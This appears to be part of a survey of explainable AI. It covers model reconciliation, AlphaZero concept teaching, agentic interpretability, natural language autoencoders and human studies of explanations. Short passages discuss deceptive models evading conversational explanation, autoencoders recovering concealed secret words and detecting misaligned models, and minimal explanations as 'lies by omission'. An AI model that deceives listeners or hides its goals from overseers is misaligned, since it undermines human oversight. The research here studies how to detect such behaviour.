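The researchers chose the concepts for Montezuma's Revenge themselves. For two versions of Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, they collected concepts from graduate students who had tried the game. Other students then compared the resulting explanations with shorter ones that gave only the action that failed or the cost of each step. They preferred the longer explanation in 19 of 20 comparisons when it gave a precondition and in 16 of 20 when it gave a cost. They rated the completeness of the explanations they chose at only 3.5 and 3.2 out of 5, respectively,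 so they evidently wanted to know more.

In another test, students played a version of Sokoban in which the box won't move until the player turns on a switch. Whenever they tried something impossible, they saw an explanation and had to start again.

| Explanation | Players | Average time to finish | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | 23 | 44 seconds | 36 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134 seconds | 53 |

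Both differences were statistically significant. The saliency maps also highlighted the switch, but players had to work out what it was for, whereas the precondition more or less stated the solution. The researchers excluded 12 of the 60 responses, from people who did not report looking at the explanation. The test shows that preconditions help people learn the rules of a game, which is a little different from understanding an AI that plays it.

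Sreedharan and colleagues describe their method as model reconciliation with an empty model of the listener. The program has the listener's concepts and foil but doesn't estimate any other beliefs, so it can't determine whether the listener already knew about the precondition.

The corrections have to agree with a model of the game, but the program never examines the network that chose the plan. If a network had learned to jump at that spot without representing the skull as dangerous, the explanation would be the same. It would still be a good reason to jump, but it wouldn't be why the network chose to jump. The researchers also warn that explanations built from people's own concepts can easily reinforce their existing biases about the task.

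Sometimes the program crosses off every candidate, which means the list lacks the concept it needs. The book suggests showing the user a state where the action fails next to one where it works, and asking what is different. This helps if the user knows the concept but forgot to mention it. If they have never had the concept, the system would have to teach it to them and find a name for it. Sreedharan and colleagues knew of no general method for this.

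### Teaching new concepts to chess grandmasters

AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy, and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in its network that people might lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

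AlphaZero chooses a move by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. At each position, a layer of the network produces a list of numbers, $z$. The researchers represent a concept as another list of the same length, $v$, and measure how strongly the concept is present by the product $v \cdot z$. To find a concept, they compare the continuation that AlphaZero chose with ones that it considered and rejected, and look for a $v$ such that

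$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every step $t$, where $z_t^{+}$ comes from the chosen continuation and $z_t^{-}$ from a rejected one. If the point of the plan is to prevent something, they reverse the inequality. They favour a $v$ made up mostly of zeros, to leave out irrelevant information. The rejected continuations play the part of foils, although AlphaZero's search supplies them and not a listener.

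This produces a great many candidates, most of them useless or already familiar. Schut and colleagues narrowed them down in several ways:

- **Difficulty:** They searched only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.
- **Teachability:** They took an early version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. They kept the concept if this helped more than training on random positions. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
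- **Novelty:** They recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. They kept a concept if they could reconstruct $v$ more accurately from the first set than from the second. This removed 27.1% of the remainder.

Fewer than 2% of the candidates remained. A concept counts as "novel" if it shows up more clearly when the network processes AlphaZero's games than when it processes human games. That is reasonable evidence that people rarely play this way, but not that nobody has thought of it.

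Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
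| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper prints 6 for the last player, which would be right if both rounds had 16 puzzles.) Together, the four went from 25% to 47%. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but the changes vary too much across concepts for it to be that small. The published counts imply a standard error of at least about 0.3, so the improvement is less certain than the paper suggests.

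Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it had only four participants. They also acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's play may have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves in general. The researchers could have tested this with a control group that studied AlphaZero's continuations from unrelated positions. They made that kind of comparison when they trained early versions of AlphaZero, but not with people.

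In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square, while AlphaZero first put it where a pawn could chase it away and then retreated it to the same square. This seemingly pointless detour draws the pawn forward, which weakens the position of Black's king and later allows White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better game. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

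Matching AlphaZero's move is an imperfect sign of understanding. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes a grandmaster who found the right move before the lesson but missed a later part of the plan, and then got a related puzzle wrong after the lesson. Grandmasters also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles but chose another.

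This method draws on the AI more directly than the Sokoban explanations do, because it takes its concepts from inside the network. Some evidence also suggests that such concepts influence the network's play. In the 2023 version, the researchers strengthened the signal for known strategic ideas, such as vacating a square, and AlphaZero got better at puzzles about them.

Nothing in the method depended on what a particular grandmaster believed. The novelty test estimates what people in general don't know, and the teachability test used another neural network as the pupil. The lesson contained examples but no statements. The researchers can describe a concept only roughly, for example as piece manoeuvres that span the whole board, so neither they nor the grandmasters can check whether the grandmasters learned the same concept that AlphaZero has. The method is closer to Bayesian teaching, which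 also relies on examples, than to correcting a belief.

### Letting the model hold the conversation

Language models already use the listener's words. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that these models should help to explain themselves. In agentic interpretability, a model talks with a user, keeps track of what the user understands, and volunteers whatever would help the user understand the model better. The paper contrasts this with "inspective" methods, in which researchers study the network from outside.

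Of the three responses, this is the closest to model reconciliation, because the AI is supposed to adapt what it tells people to an estimate of what they know and misunderstand. The estimate can be implicit, as when a model's explanation takes into account that the user said they knew nothing about gravitational waves, or it can be an explicit record of what the user has understood and what still confuses them.

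Kim and colleagues offer hypothetical examples but no experiments. A model trained on a project's code changes, results and discussions could point out patterns that the project's developers had overlooked. A version of AlphaZero that could talk might discover that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, and set puzzles accordingly. They also cite research on adding new words to a language model's vocabulary for ideas that have no name. A person could then use such a word to discuss, for instance, what the model counts as a good answer.

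Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation covers only what comes up in it, so it may miss important behaviour, especially if the model is deceptive. They therefore think inspective methods may suit high-stakes safety work better. Testing is also difficult, because the user's replies are part of the method. Two people will have different conversations, and one person may get quite different answers by changing a few words. Other language models could play the user during development, but Kim and colleagues accept that the real test is whether people get better at predicting the model or at some task, such as chess. They also note that the conversation leaves nothing a group can examine together, unless the model writes a summary at the end.

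Their answer to the problem of deception, also only a suggestion, is to combine the two approaches. Researchers would alter parts of the network during the conversation and ask the model to explain what had changed, as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with what the researchers could observe.

An honest model can still give a wrong explanation of its own behavior. Kim and colleagues write, "Models do not know why they behave as they do," and compare them to native speakers who use grammar fluently but can't state its rules. For example, a model may handle long documents badly but be unable to tell the user so. Kim and colleagues hope that the user and the model can work out the reasons together. But users usually ask for an explanation because they don't understand the model, which makes it hard for them to notice when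 the answer is wrong.

### When the AI has to estimate its own model

A planning program can easily check that its corrections agree with the AI's model, because that model is stored in a file. A language model that explains itself has no such file. It produces a description of its reasons, and its corrections may all agree with that description even if the description is wrong.

The original method had to estimate only the listener's model, but here the AI's model is also an estimate. If that estimate is wrong, the listener would have a consistent set of beliefs in which the decision makes sense, but some of those beliefs would be false. This could happen without any intent to deceive. A good estimate of the listener's beliefs could even make the problem worse, since people accept a false account more easily when it fits what they already think.

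One way round this is to read the network's activity instead of asking the model about it. In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the natural language autoencoder, which translates that activity into English and back. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) summarises the method. One language model, the verbaliser, receives the list of numbers $h$ from a layer of the network and writes a description $z$. Another, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the numbers. Training reduces the average error

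$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\| h - \text{reconstructor}(z) \big\|^2$$

so the description has to carry information about $h$. Nobody has to supply correct descriptions for this stage, which is just as well, because nobody knows what they would be.

The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the network under study. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), training was unstable when it began from unmodified copies. Researchers therefore first trained both on examples that paired the network's activity with a summary by the language model Claude of the text the network had just read. This may teach the verbaliser to write plausible summaries of a text, which might not describe what the network is doing with it.

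Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the method on three Claude models. The descriptions were readable and informative, but they also contained false claims about the text the model was processing. Further training did not make these errors less frequent. They are easy to catch by comparing the descriptions with the text, but false claims about the model's reasons would be much harder to detect.

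*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) traces the problem to the training objective, which scores the description as a whole. Suppose a network is processing a story about a robot that tucks its arm before it drives. If the description said that the robot lowers its torso instead, the reconstructor might recover the numbers almost as well, and the objective would not penalize the false detail. To test for this, the researchers reversed the main claims in descriptions from a publicly available autoencoder and rescored them. They found that descriptions could pass the reconstruction test by conveying the gist, even if not every claim was faithful.

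How much this matters depends on what the description is for. The gist may well be enough for finding a hidden word or goal. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers applied an autoencoder to the difference in activity between models trained to conceal a secret word and the original model, and recovered the word in most cases. They could also tell, before a model had produced any text, what it had been trained to do. The method did worse than the best existing ones at detecting models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, but better than a method that used only the models' outputs.

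A correction is a single claim, though, and it has to be true. If the Fetch robot's explanation gets the general subject right but names the wrong precondition, the observer will predict the wrong behaviour. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) test for more specific information that a model's own account might well leave out, such as whether a hint misled the model or whether the model silently made something up. They improved the results and reduced the number of false claims by letting the autoencoder use activity from several layers and positions in the text, among other changes. Performance on all their tests improved early in training, but long training made it worse on some of them, so a better reconstruction score doesn't guarantee a more useful description.

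*Train the Model, Not the Reader* proposes changing the network under study instead of the program that reads it. The researchers train simple readouts together with the network so that chosen facts stay easy to extract from its activity. Reconciliation requires individual claims that a program can check, and this would provide them. But someone has to choose the facts before training, and they can choose only facts that they already have the concepts to express.

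## How people give and receive corrections in experiments

Researchers usually test planning algorithms with a damaged copy of the AI's model in place of a human listener. Real people may not ask for an explanation when the theory predicts they will, or change their beliefs as the algorithm assumes. In 2019, Chakraborti and colleagues published two studies with people, both set in the damaged building of the rescue scenario. Participants wrote explanations in the first study and received them in the second.

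### Explaining a route to a teammate

In the first study, participants played the robot. They saw 12 routes, each with an accurate map and a teammate's map, which could be wrong about where the rubble was. They had to mark changes on the teammate's map that would show that the route worked and was the best one available. Twelve people had no other instructions, while another ten had to use as little information as possible.

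The researchers expected both groups to leave out irrelevant differences, but the first group mostly marked every difference between the maps, which amounts to a model patch explanation. The second group mostly gave minimally complete explanations. Plan patches were rare.

People can evidently find a short explanation when asked for one, but they don't do it by default. The researchers suggest that the first group listed everything because the maps had few differences and there was no time limit. This seems plausible, since listing everything also saves the explainer from working out which differences matter, the step that makes the algorithms slow. Marking every difference would be more work if there were a hundred.

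The researchers showed everyone how to mark up a map before the task began, which weakens the study as evidence that people naturally explain things by pointing out differences. Most people in the first group agreed that map changes were necessary to explain their routes, but were less sure that the changes were sufficient. The group that had to be brief was less confident overall.

Besides corrections, some participants wrote notes that compared the cost of the route with that of an alternative or argued against a particular foil. Others left out facts that the commander could infer from watching the robot succeed. If the robot has already driven down a corridor that looks blocked on the commander's map, the commander can work out that the corridor is open. An explanation given after the robot acts can therefore be shorter than one given in advance.

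### Judging a robot's route

In the second study, 27 people played the game as commander. They earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for misjudging a route and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Skipping a map carried no penalty. The researchers also warned players that they would lose 400 points for approving an impossible route, although none of the routes was impossible. Players with high scores could double their $10 payment.

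When the robot took its own best route, players who asked for an explanation received an MCE, a model patch or a plan patch, chosen at random. Most of them then judged the route correctly. After an MCE or a model patch, the right answer was that the route was optimal. On four or five of the 12 maps (the paper gives both numbers), a plan patch was not enough to show that the route was optimal, so the right answer was that it would work but might not be the best. Players generally got these cases right too.

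The plan patches are a more informative test than the complete explanations. A complete explanation makes the route optimal on the corrected map by definition, so someone who trusted the robot and always answered "optimal" would have been right every time without understanding anything. That answer would have been wrong only on maps where the plan patch was incomplete. On those maps, players could earn full points by doubting the robot's route, even though it really was the best one and every correction they had heard was true.

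Players did not always behave as the theory predicts. They asked needlessly in about a third of cases where a route was already optimal on their own maps, and failed to ask in about 40% of cases where it looked worse than an alternative.

The scoring helps to explain the unnecessary questions. Let $p$ be the probability that a player would judge a route correctly without help. Answering at once earns an average of

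$$50p - 20(1-p) = 70p - 20$$

points. If an explanation would make the player certain of the answer, asking first earns 45. Asking therefore pays whenever $p$ is below about 0.93, and the threat of losing 400 points made it more attractive still. A cautious player could easily be less than 93% sure about a route that was in fact optimal.

The scoring makes it harder to explain why players so often failed to ask. Chakraborti and colleagues found no clear trend over the game, such as people asking less as they came to trust the robot. They think the most likely reason is that people are limited reasoners and may not have noticed that their map offered a better route. A robot that explains itself only when asked would not correct such people, even if its model of their beliefs was right.

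The researchers checked judgments only from players who asked for an explanation. They reasoned that the others might have been working from beliefs that did not match the map on their screen, in which case the theory would not apply. This is a fair way to test whether people can use a correction once they want one. But it leaves out anyone who misjudged a route without asking, and it doesn't show how well people would have done if no explanations had been available.

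It also gives more weight to people who like to ask. In an early version of the paper, players seemed to fall into two groups, one much more inclined to ask than the other. That version bases the figure of one third on only 40 plans, and its totals are inconsistent. It lists 447 plans, but 27 people with 12 maps each would have seen 324.

Other features of the studies limit how far the results apply. The explainers were students who answered a departmental email, and the 27 commanders were aged 19 to 31. Every mistaken belief was about the map, and people could see each correction on it. They did not have to work out the consequences of an unfamiliar rule, such as one that lets the robot move only with its arm tucked. The researchers had also supplied the mistaken beliefs and warned people that their map might differ from the robot's. People probably give up a belief like that more easily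 than one they formed on their own.

Most commanders found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. In this game the robot never proposed a route that failed, so more trust was reasonable. The study could not show whether the same explanations would have made people trust a robot that was wrong.

### Corrections that the theory treats as equal

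The algorithms treat two complete explanations of the same length as equally good, whatever the corrections are about. In *Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types in Model Reconciliation*, Zahedi, Olmo and colleagues (2019) used a cargo transport task to test whether people do the same. Participants preferred explanations about the effects of actions.

This preference for corrections about effects could sometimes decide between two equally good corrections, such as telling a listener that an action does not have a certain precondition or that an earlier action satisfies it. People would presumably prefer the second, which is about an effect. But a preference is not evidence of better understanding, so a designer might not want to give it much weight.

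The theory also ignores the order of corrections, because it treats an explanation as a set. *Order Matters* (Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues, 2020) argues that people revise their expectations after each correction instead of waiting for the last one. In the paper's example, Amy suggests a trip to an outlet store. Monica tells her that the car is ready, then that the rain will stop soon, and only then that the shops are closed for a holiday. Until then, Amy continues to consider a trip that Monica could have ruled out at the start.

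The same problem arises with the Fetch robot's three corrections: moving requires a tucked arm (A), moving requires a crouch (B), and tucking the arm also makes the robot crouch (C). If the observer hears them in the order A, C, B, the plan they expect changes only once, after A. In the order A, B, C, they accept the robot's plan after A, think it needs a separate crouch after B, and change their mind again after C.

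To find a good order, Zakershahrak and colleagues estimate the effort of each step. Let $M_0$ be the listener's original model and $M_i$ their model after correction $i$. The total effort of $n$ corrections is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \sum_k \theta_k\, \psi_k(M_i, M_{i+1})$$

Each $\psi_k$ measures one kind of change between two successive models, such as how many actions differ between the plans the listener would expect before and after the correction. The weights $\theta_k$ come from the orders people chose when they explained something themselves.

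The researchers first asked people to guide someone out of an office building after an earthquake. They learned the weights from 66 responses and used them to correctly predict the order in 23 of 27 others, which came from new scenarios. In a second task, new participants had to find a safe way out of a damaged nuclear plant. They received warnings one at a time, either in the learned order, in a random order, or in order of distance from the start.

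| Order of warnings | People who found the correct plan | Workload score (lower is easier) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 26 of 27 | 41.9 |
| Random | 41 of 48 | 52.5 |
| By distance | 8 of 12 | 58.4 |

The difference in reported workload was statistically significant. The evidence on accuracy is weaker, because a gap as large as the one between the learned and random orders would arise by chance about a quarter of the time (by Fisher's exact test). The gap between the learned order and the order by distance would arise by chance less often, but only 12 people received warnings in order of distance.

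The researchers also used only 87 of 163 responses, dropping people who failed a check question or took more than four minutes. This could have distorted the comparison, because if one order was so hard that more people took too long, dropping them would have made that order look easier than it was.

### Adding a diagram

In *VizXP*, Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues (2021) tested whether a diagram helps people understand a correction. They taught participants a simple delivery task with trucks and aeroplanes, but gave them a model with one mistake. Half were not told that aeroplanes can fly only between hubs, and the other half had the wrong starting location for a package. Each participant made a plan that worked in the mistaken model, then received an explanation, answered seven questions about it, and tried to fix the plan.

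One group received the explanation as text. The other also saw a map of the locations and a diagram of the plan, with the problem highlighted. The researchers recruited 200 people and analysed the 169 who had completed the first plan and passed an attention check.

| | Text and diagram (86 people) | Text only (83 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly, out of 7 | 5.40 | 4.76 |
| People who fixed their plan | 69.8% | 62.7% |
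| Average time to fix it | 203 seconds | 251 seconds |

Only the difference in the number of correct answers was statistically significant. In both groups, people scored about half a point lower when the mistake was about the rule for aeroplanes than when it was about the package's location. The researchers did not consider this difference notable, but it is a reason for caution in generalising from the rescue studies, where every mistake was about a location.

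Roughly a third of the participants could not produce a working plan after the explanation, which is the more awkward result for model reconciliation. The theory assumes that a listener with a corrected model can work out the best plan. Here, people only needed a plan that worked, in a task with two cities and one package. Eleven people answered at least six of the seven questions correctly and still failed. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to mistakes in entering the plan, which may be right, since participants could no longer test their plans before submitting them. But some of the eleven may have understood the correction without knowing how to use it to make a plan.

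### What else people change their minds about

Model reconciliation also assumes that listeners accept the corrections they receive and change nothing else, so their corrected model is $M_L + E$. This fits a long-standing principle in the theory of belief revision that people who learn something unexpected should give up as little as possible of what they already believed. Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024) argue in *Human-Aware Belief Revision* that people often give up more.

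In one example, someone believes that worried people have insomnia and that Charlie and Diana are both worried. They then learn that Charlie doesn't have insomnia, because he has a strategy for coping with worry. The smallest change would be to make an exception for Charlie and still expect Diana to have insomnia. The person might instead drop the general rule, and with it the belief that Diana has insomnia, even though the new information was only about Charlie.

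*How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments. A typical problem gave people a rule (worried people find it difficult to concentrate), a fact (Alice was worried), and new information that conflicted with the two combined (Alice did not find it difficult to concentrate). Each experiment also included harder problems with two rules.

| Experiment | People | What they did | What the researchers called non-minimal | Share of responses |
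|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | Explained the conflict themselves | Rejecting or qualifying a rule | 83% |
| 2 | 60 | Received an explanation and revised the statements | Changing a rule, or more than two statements | 86% |
| 3 | 60 | Did the same, with each rule split into four specific cases | Changing more statements than necessary | 67% |

The first two experiments show that people would much rather qualify a rule than deny a fact. They don't show that people change more than they need to, since giving up either the rule or the fact removes the conflict. Vasileiou and colleagues acknowledge that classical theory treats the two changes as equally small, but they call changing the rule non-minimal because a rule supports more conclusions than a single fact does.

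The third experiment is a better test because it compares the number of changes people made with the number required. In the simplest problems, people changed an average of 2.14 statements when one was enough. In the two kinds of problem with two rules, they changed an average of 2.87 statements in the kind that required one change and 3.81 in the kind that required at most two.

Some of these extra changes seem reasonable. The explanation for Alice was that people with effective coping strategies may be able to concentrate even when worried. That is a reason to doubt the rule for other people too, so someone who qualified all four cases may have been applying what they had just learned. The count also treats adding an exception to a statement the same as discarding it.

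A learner who always makes the smallest possible revision to their beliefs can fail where other methods succeed. *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (2025), a theoretical paper, shows this for a learner trying to work out which of several possible states of the world is the true one.

In model reconciliation, the AI may not know what the listener believes after an explanation, even if it knew exactly what they believed before. Suppose the Fetch robot tells an observer that moving requires a tucked arm. The observer might wrongly conclude that the robot can't do anything with its arm out, which the robot never said, and then wonder how it picked up the block. A monotonic explanation would not prevent this, because it guarantees only that further true corrections can't overturn the plan.

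Vasileiou and Yeoh propose a revision rule that allows larger changes. The listener adds the explanation to their beliefs and then restores consistency by removing any set of statements, as long as the fact being explained still follows from what remains. In Charlie's case, the listener could either make an exception to the general rule or drop that rule entirely. Which one a person chooses depends on their earlier beliefs, scepticism and openness to new information, and the researchers leave that for later work. A robot therefore could not yet use the revision rule to predict what a particular listener will believe after an explanation.

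## How a short and true explanation can mislead

The Fetch robot's shortest explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm (A). This is true, but it leaves the observer with two mistaken beliefs. They still think the robot can drive with its torso raised, because they haven't been told that moving requires a crouch (B). They also think tucking the arm leaves the torso where it was, because they haven't been told that tucking makes the robot crouch (C).

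These mistakes can cause trouble later. A fact the observer learns afterward may make the plan look wrong. The observer may accept the plan only because of a mistake, or wrongly predict what the robot will do in a new task. They may also take the fact that the robot didn't mention crouching as evidence that crouching doesn't matter.

### A later fact can overturn it

An observer who hears A from the robot and later reads B in the manual thinks the plan is impossible. Both facts about the robot are true, but the observer understands its plan less well after learning B than when they knew only A.

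They could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the plan is faulty, that the manual is out of date, or that the robot's explanation was false. This is why Sreedharan and colleagues want explanations to be monotonic.

Doctors and teachers also simplify, but unlike a teacher, who controls the order of the lessons, a robot does not control when its observer reads the manual. If the observer is a passer-by who will never read it, the risk of misleading them is small, and a second correction would probably waste their time.

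In some tasks, such as Rover and Logistics, a monotonic explanation is no longer than a minimally complete explanation (MCE). But the search for an MCE stops at the first complete set of corrections it finds, so if two sets of the same size are complete and only one is monotonic, the program may return the other. It could check for monotonicity before answering, but with ten differences between the models and a two-correction explanation, the listener could still learn any combination of the other eight, so a full check would cover 256 models.

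### It can depend on a mistake

Correction A makes the plan look right because the observer's two remaining mistakes cancel out. The observer imagines that the robot tucks its arm, keeps its torso up and drives away, which the real robot can't do.

Searching for the shortest explanation tends to leave mistakes like these uncorrected, because correcting one makes the explanation longer and may raise a new doubt that the AI has to settle. If the robot added B to its explanation, it would also have to add C to make the plan look possible again.

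Unless observers later read about crouching and discover that something is missing, they will go on accepting the plan for partly false reasons, with nothing to prompt them to question it.

In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that one could call minimal explanations "lies by omission", because the AI may rely on a person's false beliefs to keep the explanation short. They then set the point aside and use "lie" only for statements that the AI knows to be false.

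The label "lie by omission" fits in one respect, because the program has a list of every difference between the two models, including the observer's mistake. But people who lie by omission usually want the other person to go on believing something false, whereas the program leaves the mistake uncorrected only because correcting it would make the explanation longer. That excuse is weaker for a designer who knows how the search works and chooses it anyway.

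Every explanation leaves something out because nobody can list every factor in an event's causal history, as Harding and colleagues point out. Doctors have long argued about how much to tell patients, and the book by Sreedharan and colleagues cites an 1895 defence of withholding information. But not mentioning a rare side effect is different from letting a patient go on wrongly believing that a pill is an antibiotic so that they'll take it.

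Monotonicity formally distinguishes these cases. An explanation is monotonic if the plan would still look optimal whatever else the listener learned from the AI's model. In that case, the AI has only left out information. Otherwise, some true correction would make the plan no longer look optimal, and the listener's acceptance depends on not hearing that correction.

### It may not help with the next task

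An explanation that justifies one plan can leave uncorrected a mistake that matters a great deal for the next. In one version of the rescue scenario, the commander expects the robot to use a corridor that is now full of rubble, and thinks the robot's actual route is blocked. The robot only has to say that its route is open. Its plan is then the best one on the commander's map, "even though further differences exist", as Sreedharan and colleagues put it. The commander still thinks the other corridor is clear, and could send a rescue worker down it.

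Suppose the Fetch robot now has to drive somewhere without a block. It may start with its arm out or tucked and its torso up or down. The observer predicts that it will follow the plan that is optimal in their corrected model.

| Corrections the observer knows | Arm out, torso up | Arm out, torso down | Arm tucked, torso up | Arm tucked, torso down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Move (wrong) | Move (wrong) | Move (wrong) | Move |
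| A | Tuck, move | Tuck, move | Move (wrong) | Move |
| A and B | Tuck, crouch, move (wrong) | Tuck, move | Crouch, move | Move |
| A and C | Tuck, move | Tuck, move | Move (wrong) | Move |
| B and C | Crouch or tuck, then move (may be wrong) | Move (wrong) | Crouch or tuck, then move | Move |
| A, B and C | Tuck, move | Tuck, move | Crouch or tuck, then move | Move |

The last row is also what the robot does, since an observer with all three corrections has the robot's own model.

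An observer who knows A and C expects a robot with a tucked arm and a raised torso to drive off at once, but it will lower its torso first. An observer who knows B and C makes a similar mistake about a crouched robot whose arm is out. Both pairs are monotonic, so no further correction can make the original plan look wrong, but the observer can still make wrong predictions about other plans.

Here the guarantee does not help with prediction. Adding C to A makes the explanation monotonic but leaves the observer's predictions unchanged. Explaining B and C together is also monotonic, yet it leads to worse predictions than explaining A alone. The original plan looks impossible to an observer who knows A and B, but that observer is right about all three of the other starting positions.

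How much each error matters depends on how often the situation comes up. None of the robot's actions in this example raises its torso, so it will be upright with its arm tucked only if someone puts it in that position. If nobody does, an observer who knows only A will never be wrong. But the robot can easily be crouched with its arm out, because it has a separate crouch action. An operator who had learned B and C might drive it in that position. Sreedharan and colleagues include a photograph of a Fetch with a fractured head, which they present as the result of a mistaken model of its actions.

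The table is also accurate only if people learn exactly what the robot tells them. According to research reviewed in *Explanation Navigator* (2026), people often generalize from an explanation of one decision to the whole system, and a simplified explanation can make them overestimate how well they understand the system. An observer who has heard A may therefore be more confident in a wrong prediction than one who has heard nothing.

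The evidence is mixed on whether language models' explanations help people predict the models' behaviour in new cases, and studies usually test other models instead of people. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained two language models to explain their own mistakes and unusual behaviour. Five other models then predicted how changes to the input would affect that behaviour. The explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations' confident, specific claims were often wrong. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), leading models' explanations made their behaviour easier to predict across seven domains. Neither study isolates the problem in the Fetch example, where the robot's explanation is true but incomplete.

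A short explanation that covers only the plan the observer asked about seems enough for someone who is just curious. But someone who has to work with the robot needs to know what it will do next, and a question about one plan may be the robot's only chance to tell them.

### The listener may learn something from silence

A short explanation can also give the listener a new false belief. In the theory of conversation that Harding and colleagues use, listeners consider why a speaker chose one message and not another. An observer who hears only about the arm may reason that the robot would have mentioned crouching if it mattered.

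Suppose that the observer has no idea whether moving requires a crouch and puts the chance at 50%. Let $q$ be the probability, in their view, that the robot would mention such a requirement if it existed. After the robot mentions only the arm, the observer's probability that moving requires a crouch should be

$$\frac{0.5\,(1-q)}{0.5\,(1-q) + 0.5} = \frac{1-q}{2-q}$$

This is about 9% if $q$ is 0.9, and zero if $q$ is 1. But a robot that gives the shortest explanation would mention only the arm in either case, so its silence is not evidence. The observer should have stayed at 50%, but has become nearly certain of something false.

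The basic planning method can't represent this change. In a planning model, an action either has a precondition or lacks it, so an observer with no opinion about crouching looks the same as one who firmly believes it doesn't matter. The program would record that the explanation had not changed the observer's beliefs about crouching.

Psychologists have studied the same problem in teaching. Gweon and Asaba (2018) use the term "sin of omission" for misleading a learner with information that is true but incomplete. In their example, a teacher demonstrates only one of a new toy's several functions. A learner who assumes the teacher chose the most helpful demonstration will conclude that the toy does only one thing.

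Children notice such omissions when they know about the other functions. In an earlier experiment that Gweon and Asaba describe, six- and seven-year-olds watched a puppet demonstrate one function of a toy to a learner. They rated the puppet lower when the toy had three other functions than when it had none. In a follow-up, six-year-olds explored a toy more widely if the teacher had previously left something out. People can evidently compensate for an explainer who omits things, but only once they know that the explainer does so.

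The obvious remedy is to explain everything, but an AI that listed hundreds of differences between its model and a person's could easily bury the one that mattered. Gweon, Shafto and Schulz point out in *Development of Children's Sensitivity to Overinformativeness in Learning and Teaching* that information a beginner needs may be superfluous for someone who already knows the subject. In their study, children aged five to seven preferred exhaustive demonstrations for beginners, even though these took more effort.

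### When the AI misjudges the listener

How much an AI should say depends on what the listener already knows, and the AI may be wrong about that. In the story by Shvo and colleagues, Mary doesn't tell Bob the floor is wet if she thinks he already knows. If she is wrong and Bob relies on her for such warnings, he may take her silence as a sign that the floor is dry.

Shvo and colleagues suggest that a listener could use the same kind of reasoning, about what the explainer believes, to make up for the explainer's mistakes. If Mary misjudges what Bob knows because she confuses him with Tom, and mentions only the hole in the roof, Bob could still work out that it must have rained, since a hole wouldn't wet the floor by itself.

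They call an explainer's beliefs about a listener adequate if they correctly identify which statements would explain a given fact to that listener. Using $\text{Expl}(j, \alpha, \beta)$ for "$\alpha$ explains $\beta$ to person $j$", the beliefs of explainer $i$ are adequate if, for every statement $\alpha$,

$$B_i\,\text{Expl}(j, \alpha, \beta) \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \text{Expl}(j, \alpha, \beta)$$

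This is a modest standard because it applies to one fact at a time. Mary could know exactly what would explain the wet floor to Tom and have no idea what else would puzzle him. In the story she goes further, telling Tom about the hole and also that a handyman is coming the next day. The handyman doesn't explain the wet floor, but now Tom won't be surprised when someone arrives to fix the roof.

### When a longer explanation is better

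Harding and colleagues give an example in which the shorter of two true explanations is clearly worse. Bob comes home and finds some of his milk gone. He knows that one or both of his roommates Charlie and Dana took it, and he asks a third roommate, Alice, why it's gone. Charlie and Dana both took it. "Because Charlie took it" is true and fully accounts for the missing milk, so a program that looked for the smallest explanation could give only that answer.

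But Bob wants to know whom to confront. Harding and colleagues give him these rewards:

| Bob confronts | Only Charlie took it | Only Dana took it | Both took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Dana | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose Bob thinks the three possibilities are equally likely and always picks the option with the highest average reward. If Alice says nothing, he confronts both roommates, which is right, and gets a reward of 1. If she names only Charlie and he takes her literally, confronting Charlie alone and confronting both look equally good, so he is right half the time and gets 0.5 on average. If he assumes she would have named Dana too had Dana been involved, he confronts only Charlie and gets 0. With these numbers, the short and true answer leaves Bob worse off than no answer.

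Naming both roommates brings the reward back to 1. Harding and colleagues add that, according to psychologists, people often prefer explanations that cite more causes.

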